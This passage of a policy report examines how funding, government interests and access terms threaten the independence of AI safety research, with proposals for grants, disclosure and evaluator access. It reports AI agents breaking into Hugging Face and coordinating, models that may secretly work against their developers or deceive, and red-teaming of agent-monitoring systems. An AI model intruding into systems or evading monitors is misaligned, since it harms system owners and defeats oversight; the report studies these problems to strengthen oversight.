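Research involving Meta has also used different standards of proof for benefits and harms. In a study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit if chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10% of the time. A later project with academics estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump in 2020 by 2.6%. The probability of a result at least that strong arising by chance was 1.5%, which rose to 7.6% after the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The team used a 5% limit and so reported no significant effect, although the result would have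 met the 10% limit in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, but a company that is strict about harms and lenient about benefits can make its product look better without breaking any rule.

A sponsor can mislead readers by choosing which studies are published, even if every study is sound. Suppose ten teams test whether a model leaks private data, and four find that it does. If the sponsor allows publication of the six reassuring papers and only one of the others, readers see one failure in seven tests instead of four in ten.

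Self-censorship is the hardest influence to document, because an unwritten paper leaves no record. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who depend on a platform's data may hold back results for fear of losing access, but they do not measure how often this happens. A doctoral student who hopes to work at OpenAI, or a professor whose grant is up for renewal, has a similar reason to be cautious.

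A company can also bias a field's findings without changing any researcher's views, by funding those whose methods are less likely to find problems. In a hypothetical field, 100 laboratories each publish one safety study a year. Half use short tests, which find a problem 20% of the time, and half use long tests, which find one 60% of the time, so 40% of all studies report a problem. If a developer then funds the laboratories with short tests to publish three studies a year each, the share falls to 30%, although no researcher has changed methods. Something similar happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe.

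### The evidence from medicine

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and four co-authors, reviews 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies. The range shows which values fit the data reasonably well. A dash means the review's summary gives no rating.

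| Outcome | Ratio | 95% range | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 | – |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 | – |

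A ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would favour a product if 50 of every 100 other studies did. The evidence is too limited to show whether sponsorship affects findings on harm.

The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment, and about as well on the other standard checks. Lundh and co-authors therefore concluded that the usual checklists for judging a study do not detect the bias. Company-sponsored papers more often drew conclusions that their own data did not support, which suggests one place to look for it. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the researchers also list the framing of the question, the design and the analysis among the possible causes.

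The ratio may still overstate the effect of sponsorship, because companies choose which trials to fund and may pay for a large one only when a drug already looks promising.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion but has the same weakness. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding.

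Independent researchers can be biased as well. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal tests of these cholesterol drugs reported larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them. One possible reason is that a striking result helps an academic's career, while a company loses money if it takes a useless drug into human trials. Funding bias therefore depends on what the funder gains from a particular answer, and a network can't assume that research is neutral just because no company paid for it.

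### What studies of AI have measured

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) made the comparison between technology and tobacco companies well known. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Their data predate ChatGPT and today's frontier developers, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

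Newer counts of papers with ties to companies differ depending on how they define a tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded less than 2% of the papers in 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, almost 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. The first method misses any funding that authors did not acknowledge, while the second counts a company's own research as well as its collaborations with universities.

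Company-funded papers also get more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018–2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This does not show that the papers are biased, because companies could be paying for better equipment or choosing researchers who are already successful.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems after release, such as bias. Alignment and testing are also the core of the proposed network's agenda. If the network took its priorities from the existing literature, it could therefore adopt the companies' priorities even if it took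 none of their money.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of a neighbouring field, examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author who had recently been funded by, worked with or been employed by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This fits the theory that companies direct attention towards users, but researchers who study users may instead need company data more. The study also defines ties broadly, so a paper about Facebook counts if one author previously worked with Google.

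None of these studies compares the findings of company-funded AI research with those of other research on the same question. Such a comparison is easier in medicine, where most trials declare their funding and many measure the same outcome. Bosten and Kleinberg propose tracking how researchers' work changes after they join a company. Researchers could also compare the failures that company-funded and other teams report when they test the same models. A study would need roughly 210 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in medicine, from 50% to about 64%. Until someone runs such a study, the lack of a measured effect in AI is not evidence that funding has no effect.

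### The AI Safety Fund

Developers already pay for outside research on the kind of AI they build through the AI Safety Fund, which they set up in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave money, as did Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The total is over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, has managed the money since then.

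An association of developers now manages grants to people who test its members' models. It could influence the research even without rejecting critical proposals, because applicants might avoid submitting projects they expect the developers to dislike. The association also manages the foundations' contributions, so their funding no longer does much to separate the research from the developers.

The Frontier Model Forum says it took over the fund because Meridian was winding down. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million. The Forum said it chose them from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process". The fund had requested these proposals in late 2024, when Meridian still ran it, so the takeover did not determine the subjects of the calls. Some of the projects could also produce results that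 developers would not welcome. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm.

However, the announcement does not name the reviewers or state who made the final decisions and whether grantees can publish without the Forum's consent. Publishing those details would resolve much of the concern. The Forum also plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so it matters who decides what counts as a bottleneck.

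The fund is too small to steer the whole field, but it shows how a global fund could lose its separation from donors. Its independent administrator closed and the donors' association was available to replace it, so nobody had to plan a takeover. A network could avoid this by naming a reserve administrator in its founding documents and barring donors and their associations from the role.

### Governments and their interests

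Government institutes do not need developers' money, but they answer to ministers. In February 2026 NIST announced that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for "gold-standard measurement science". The Commerce Secretary had told the institute to help industry develop voluntary standards. Britain's AI minister wants testing to encourage people to adopt AI, which could give his institute a reason to prefer reassuring results.

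These statements describe aims and do not show that anyone changed a score. The joint tests offer some protection, because the institutes publish their methods and correct one another's mistakes. Politics is more likely to affect which models an institute tests and what it tests them for. If an institute tested eight Chinese models for censorship but only two American ones, every score could be accurate and the overall impression could still be misleading.

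A government can also have power over the companies its scientists study. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models worldwide. The department reversed the order 18 days later. Scientists in that department and their superiors may know that a finding could help justify or lift such an order.

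Public employment can also help keep research independent. An institute's staff can have secure salaries and a legal mandate, and a parliament can ask why the institute did not publish a result. A network could use these strengths by letting each institute run its own tests while scientists from several countries decide which models to compare.

International bodies have their own interests. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the UN's AI panel describes UN agencies competing for a shrinking pool of donations and lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates. Member states therefore did not want the UN's technology office alone to support the panel. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the head of that office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from two other UN agencies. The *FAQ* also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work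 and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. Tucker and colleagues want a formal barrier between the scientists and the secretariat, because the technology office has its own policies to promote.

### Foundations with a stake or a cause

Some of the philanthropists who fund independent research have invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, whose foundations are among the field's main funders, also invested. The three may hold different stakes today. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's assets are OpenAI stock or rights to it. If its grantees found a fault that delayed an OpenAI product, the foundation could lose far more from a fall in the share price than it spent on the research.

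A foundation's beliefs can also influence the research it funds. Trustees who think that AI may escape human control will naturally fund people who study that danger. A laboratory that depends on them may then have a reason to report alarming behaviour and little reason to publish a dull result. This bias would run opposite to a developer's, but the two would not cancel out. If a company-funded paper finds no problem with fraud and a foundation-funded paper finds a serious risk of sabotage, readers are left with two doubtful results on different subjects.

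A report's emphasis can affect policy even if no funder has influenced it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the panel's first short brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for treating the attack mainly as a failure to align the models. They blame the company's poor security and oversight. The panel's explanation would justify more government funding for alignment research, while theirs would justify making companies pay for the damage. The brief does discuss legal liability, so the dispute is largely about emphasis, and the critics offer no evidence that a funder influenced the brief. In their earlier article on the panel, Tucker and colleagues disclosed that their own laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation.

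### Declarations and recusal

The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) distinguishes strong opinions from conflicts of interest. A person has a conflict only if they could gain directly and materially from a report's contents. Under this definition, a sincere belief that AI is dangerous, or harmless, is not a conflict. The distinction is useful because a rule that excluded everyone with an opinion would exclude most experts. The IPCC tries to balance strong opinions when it chooses people.

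The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy applies only to current interests. Under the same rule, a scientist who owned shares in Anthropic would have a conflict, but one who had sold them last year or hoped to work there next year probably would not. The policy therefore does little to stop people who want a grant or a job from censoring themselves.

Other bodies differ in how much they reveal about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Members of the UN's AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, but its first report did not include their declarations. Public declarations would be better for a global network, because countries without a seat on a review committee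 could check them.

Voluntary disclosure often fails. Only 13% of the social media papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined declared a competing interest, although 49% had ties that the journals' rules covered. Of the 227 papers that stated they had no competing interests, 42% had such ties. The problem also occurs in policy writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent AI policy article had undisclosed company affiliations.

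Even a truthful declaration may be too vague to help. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that 95 of 192 trials of cholesterol drugs declared company funding, but only 20 of those explained what the sponsor had done. In 19 of the 20, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped to write the paper. A network's declarations should therefore state the amount, the date and the sponsor's role in the work. Staff could check a random sample against researchers' CVs. This is worth doing because, in the social media study, public records revealed only 14% of the years in which journal editors had received company funding.

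Disclosing a conflict of interest informs readers but does not remove the conflict. To remove it, a network needs recusal, where people with a stake in a decision take no part in it. If two members of a ten-person grant panel have worked with an applicant, the other eight can decide without them. Recusal is much harder when nearly everyone has the same tie. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that it might be difficult to fill a panel judging research critical of it with people who have never received its grants.

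The EU goes further and bars anyone who works for an AI provider, or has a contract with one, from the expert panel for its AI law. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubts that the European Commission can manage conflicts of interest on the panel, because companies have spent years building influence in universities and think tanks. It also warns that developers could challenge the panel's decisions in court if the members were not impartial. A ban on current employment is practical, but banning all past ties would probably exclude many of the people who know frontier models best. A network might therefore apply the wider ban only to the few people who make final funding decisions.

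### Rules for grants, publication and checking

Arm's-length grant-making prevents a donor from picking researchers whose methods suit it. OpenAI has promised not to influence the Alignment Project's selection of projects, but a rule that binds every donor would be easier to enforce. Donors can still stop giving, and reviewers may keep that in mind. Reviewers may also have ties to the industry. In social media research, 34% of academic editors had ties to the companies, compared with 21% of authors, so a panel of prominent researchers may be less independent than the field as a whole. A fund could include reviewers from outside AI, such as statisticians or medical researchers, although they would need help with the technical details.

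Having many donors protects a fund's independence only if their interests differ. If the only rule were that no donor may provide more than 15% of the budget, five developers could together provide 75%. A better rule would also limit the combined share of developers and their large shareholders, for example to 25%, so that the fund could survive if they all left at once.

A fixed right to publish is the most direct protection against selective publication. The contract could give a funder 30 days to point out errors, personal data or instructions that would help an attacker, with an outside referee to settle disputes. The funder would have no right to change the conclusions. A right to publish does not help if the funder controlled the study from the start. When Meta worked with academics to study the 2020 US election, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the project's independent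 observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". A contract also cannot make researchers write a paper they fear the funder will dislike, though longer grants would reduce the pressure.

Registering methods in advance limits a team's freedom to choose whichever analysis gives the best answer. For an AI evaluation, the team would record the model version, the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring rule before it began. But if the record were public, a developer could train its model to pass. The team could instead deposit the plan with a neutral body and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan. After the test, readers could compare the plan with what the team did.

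Registration has limits. In the study of highly cited medical trials, results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and highly cited trials are not typical, but there is no sign in these figures that publishing a protocol removes the bias. The Meta election project was also preregistered, yet one of its studies disclosed about three dozen departures from the plan. Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research, which became known only after publication. A company can also look at its data privately before registering a study, so someone independent has to supervise data collection too.

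Having a rival team repeat an evaluation can catch problems that the paperwork misses. A network could repeat a random one in five of the evaluations it funds, without telling the original teams which ones. If a team had skewed ten results, the network would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them. The second team should have different funders and write its own scoring software, so that it does not inherit the first team's errors.

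A rival team may also have a reason to exaggerate disagreement. Before the second test, both teams should agree on how large a difference would count as a failure to replicate, and a third party should keep the full records of both. The original team would have to save its logs and the exact model version, since the developer may change or withdraw the model before the second test. The developer must also give the second team the same access as the first, which no funding rule can guarantee.

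## How can outside researchers get models, computing power and results?

Outside researchers need permission from a developer or a government to examine unreleased models and company records, and few get it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, but the four agreements OpenAI signed in November were much narrower. Researchers also need enough computing power, because a tester with a small computing budget may miss a dangerous ability that one with a larger budget would detect.

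### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers company records. The questions in the table are examples.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question it can answer |
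|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Send prompts to a model already on sale | Does the model refuse to write a scam in Hausa? |
| Black-box access before release | Query an unreleased model, sometimes with its filters off and its written reasoning visible | Could it plan a cyberattack if its safeguards failed? |
| Grey-box | See some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close is the model to giving a dangerous answer? |
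| White-box | Inspect all the internals and fine-tune the model (train it further) | Can a little extra training remove its safeguards? |
| Company records | Read code, training data and internal test results | Did the training reward deception? |

If a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, a black-box tester who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it. A grey-box tester can read the 2% probability directly if the answer is a single word. Queries can therefore prove that a model is dangerous, but finding no dangerous answers is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

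Outside evaluators also need enough time and information. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer period, such as 20 working days, would let evaluators design new tests and repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Knowing what the developer has already tested helps them choose other areas to test.

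Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators run approved analyses remotely, without handing over the weights. Some of the more secure tools are still too slow or awkward to use at scale.

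The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box for a large jump in ability, and white-box when the decision to release a model depends on the result. Any contract would need to define these terms, because *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" in almost the opposite sense, to mean access to a system's logs and instructions but none of the model's internals.

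### What open-weight models make possible

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can inspect it, retrain it and keep the exact version for later checks. The developer cannot suspend the researcher's account or withdraw that copy. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that releases such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek let users evaluate performance themselves. Such releases usually come without the full training data or the company's internal test results, so researchers may see that a model deceives users but be unable to trace the cause.

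The Singapore organisers estimated that open models lag by 3 to 12 months, which can mean a large gap in hacking ability. In evaluations by government institutes, cited by the Paris Peace Forum, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. At that rate, a model 3 months ahead could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long, and one 12 months ahead almost 6 times as long. This assumes that the general lag also applies to hacking.

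Open models are a poor guide to what the most capable current AI can do. They are also risky because criminals can download them and remove the safeguards.

### Who grants access, and on what terms

Developers offer several kinds of access. OpenAI's researcher programme has offered up to $1,000 in credits for its released models. At the prices assumed earlier, that would easily cover the Hausa chat and agent tests but only a third of the maximum bill for the hacking test. OpenAI also considers outside reviews of its methods and asks specialists to try models on tasks from their own work. In both cases the company decides whom to admit.

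Government institutes are in a stronger position, but companies still give them access mostly voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary partnerships. The American institute has assessed dozens of frontier models, some in classified settings, according to the Paris Peace Forum. A June 2026 executive order added secret tests in which the National Security Agency assesses models' hacking ability, with findings to be shared only "as appropriate". A university in Brazil gains little from such tests unless it receives the results.

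Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is obeying the law when it lacks the information to judge. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined. But the experts work on the Commission's behalf, and Article 92 gives other researchers no right to pursue their own questions.

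A government can also cut off access. In June 2026, a US export-control order disabled two Anthropic models worldwide for 18 days. A researcher in Nairobi who was testing either model would have had to stop, and could not have repeated earlier results until the models returned. The order prompted calls in India for faster work on domestic models. The European Commission now plans a blueprint for access to advanced AI, covering what to do if a provider or government cuts it off. For a research network, the cheapest precaution is to run part of every long project on an open-weight model.

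### What the Hugging Face inquiry could see

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The investigators could read transcripts of what the agents had written and done, which no outsider could have learned by querying a public model. They used the transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had coordinated. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* called their 91-page report the most comprehensive account of the incident at the time.

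The investigators had little time, however. OpenAI first planned to give them two days on its premises, then extended this to six days over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A two-day inquiry would therefore have relied on incomplete records.

OpenAI also limited the period under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say it ran from 26 June to 13 July, while The Indian Express says it covered only the week of the attack. Either way, it excluded most of the two months in which the agents had been breaking into systems. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

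There was also so much text that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Wijk said that these agents were often swayed by the reasoning of the agents they were studying. Three people could not check everything themselves in six days, so more staff might have improved the findings as much as more data would have.

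OpenAI removed some non-public information, but the investigators said that, except where they noted it, none of it was important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from the company. Reuters reports that a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced their judgement in writing and redacting. They were open about this and stood by their findings. The case still clearly shows how dependence on access can affect a report without any order from the company.

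METR had published a more demanding list of requirements in July. According to The Decoder, a thorough inquiry would let researchers run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. An even deeper inquiry would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. This would require retraining a model, which probably only the developer could afford.

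### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators could observe a model during training, speak to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

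Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, that would be at least $400 million a year, compared with the $570 million in Manifund's table of AI safety funders for 2025. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

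On the same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter that set minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so it appears to fail the first condition. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though critics point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it can more easily turn down unacceptable terms than a small university group could.

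The hardest negotiations have been about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports.

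OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, over four months, study whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
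| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internals of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though some findings will be public |

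ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the task. This is an improvement on testing a finished model from outside, but assessors still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more staff, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

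None of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is a more serious gap. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticises the company's control over what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

The part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that governs publication deserves copying because it lets Apollo tell readers where evidence is missing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing evidence weakens its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot confirm it independently, it needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses to give one, Apollo can report the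 refusal.

Earlier work suggests that wider access can produce useful results. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had given it. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood, and found new weaknesses both times. METR reported these findings itself, but a company has little reason to invent faults in its own monitoring.

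Faculty and OpenAI's four assessors are all based in Britain or the United States. A global network is unlikely to persuade a developer to admit dozens of national teams, but it could ask for one or two places on each embedded team for researchers from other countries. These researchers would gain experience they could not get at home, and could suggest tests that the regular staff had not considered.

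### Protection for researchers without an invitation

A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to give dangerous advice may break the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account, and in some countries the researcher also risks prosecution under computer-crime law. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and his co-authors proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they followed the developer's rules for reporting problems.

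A criminal can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and co-authors suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers beforehand, and that companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Vetting through universities works less well for researchers who are independent or whose university is unknown to the company. A global network could vet these researchers itself.

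No leading developer appears to have adopted both promises in full. In 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though the exact scope remained unclear. In 2025, Longpre and others also proposed a standard format for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending the reports to every affected company. GovAI staff contributed to this work, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

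A company's promise also does not bind a government. A tester in Nairobi could have OpenAI's permission and still be subject to Kenyan law, so a network would need legal advice in each country where it funds this work.

Employees who help outsiders may need protection too. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face inquiry, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now be more cautious about what they tell assessors. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the evaluators' letter, which calls for protection from retaliation.

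### Why a poorer team may understate a risk

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a certain system. A team that can afford only one attempt has a 5% chance of discovering this. With ten attempts the chance is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%. The team with one attempt would probably report that the model cannot break in, while a criminal with more money could keep running the model until it did.

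Longer attempts can also help. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, ten attempts would cost $100 at the lower limit and $1,000 at the higher one. Frontier models often cost several times more.

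The effect does not always appear. Doubling the token limit made no significant difference in the Network's hacking tests, though that was a much smaller increase and those open models may have been too weak to use the extra tokens. Teams can therefore report results at several budgets. If the score is still rising at their largest budget, they should present it as a minimum. The Paris Peace Forum warns that an evaluator otherwise reports "the limits of its budget as the limits of the system".

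### Shared computing power

Public computing schemes could reduce this problem, but most serve researchers in the country or region that pays for them. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, supports researchers at American institutions. Britain's AI Research Resource mainly serves users in Britain, and the EU's shared supercomputers serve users in member and associated countries. India's subsidised chips are for Indian users. A scientist in Ghana will usually need a partner in one of these places to lead the application.

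The International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-led project launched in 2024, is closer to what a global network needs. It aims to give researchers in poorer regions, starting with Africa, scientific support and access to supercomputers in Europe. It covers AI for social benefit broadly and has no programme dedicated to frontier safety.

For studies of model internals, sharing a running model may work better than sharing chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers examine their internals remotely. If a model needs 16 chips, ten teams sharing one copy need to rent only 16 chips, rather than 160 for separate copies. A network could pay for a similar service and reserve places for researchers in developing countries. Small teams would then not need to hire engineers to maintain their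 own servers.

Even generous computing schemes may not suit safety testing. The Paris Peace Forum found that public computing power is growing but that little of it is set up for realistic cyber tests. A university may forbid hacking exercises on its supercomputer. Closed models also run on the developer's servers, so researchers need credits from the developer or money to pay for usage, even if they have free chips.

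### Getting the results, and deciding what to withhold

Published methods and software are the easiest to share. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and anyone can add new tests to it. A team in Dhaka can use Inspect to repeat a test from London if it can pay for the model and the London team has published its questions and settings. GovAI researchers helped write STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. STREAM could help readers judge a result even if the questions must stay secret.

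Language is another barrier. METR published its account of the Hugging Face inquiry in English, Spanish and Chinese, which is unusually helpful but leaves out readers of Arabic, French or Kiswahili. Machine translation is cheap, and a network could pay a local specialist to check the summary and key terms, but translating every full paper would be a poor use of money.

Some results should stay private, at least for a time. Cybersecurity researchers who find a fault often tell the company first and publish after an agreed period, such as 90 days. The same practice would suit many jailbreaks, but developers cannot completely fix a fault in an open-weight model because old copies remain in use.

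Sharing secrets widely is also risky. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had seen nothing sensitive. If each institute holding a secret had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year would be 18% with ten institutes and 64% with 50.

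The developer and its home government now make most of these decisions. Both have relevant knowledge, but a developer may call an embarrassing finding a trade secret, and a government may want to keep an advantage over its rivals. The countries left out usually cannot object because they do not know the finding exists.

A network could reduce this problem by sharing warnings with every government but giving the details of an attack only to a few secure institutes. If a test showed that a model could disable a common type of water pump, every government could learn which pumps were at risk, how serious the danger was and how to protect them. Even a warning can give attackers a hint, so the network might have to delay it until a fix was ready.

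A small panel could make these decisions for research the network funds. It would include scientists from countries with and without frontier developers, and specialists in the relevant danger. Developers could give evidence but not vote. The panel would record its reasons and reconsider every six months whether each finding should stay secret, since a finding about an old model may soon be harmless. It should judge whether a recipient can protect the information and needs it for defence, and should not exclude a country just for being poor or belonging to a rival bloc.

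Governments would almost certainly refuse to let such a panel release their classified results, and some might refuse to send any attack details to a rival. The panel would therefore have the most influence over university research, where no government has yet imposed secrecy. It would also need authority to warn an affected country even when the developer objects, and the network would have to write that authority into its contracts before granting money or arranging access.
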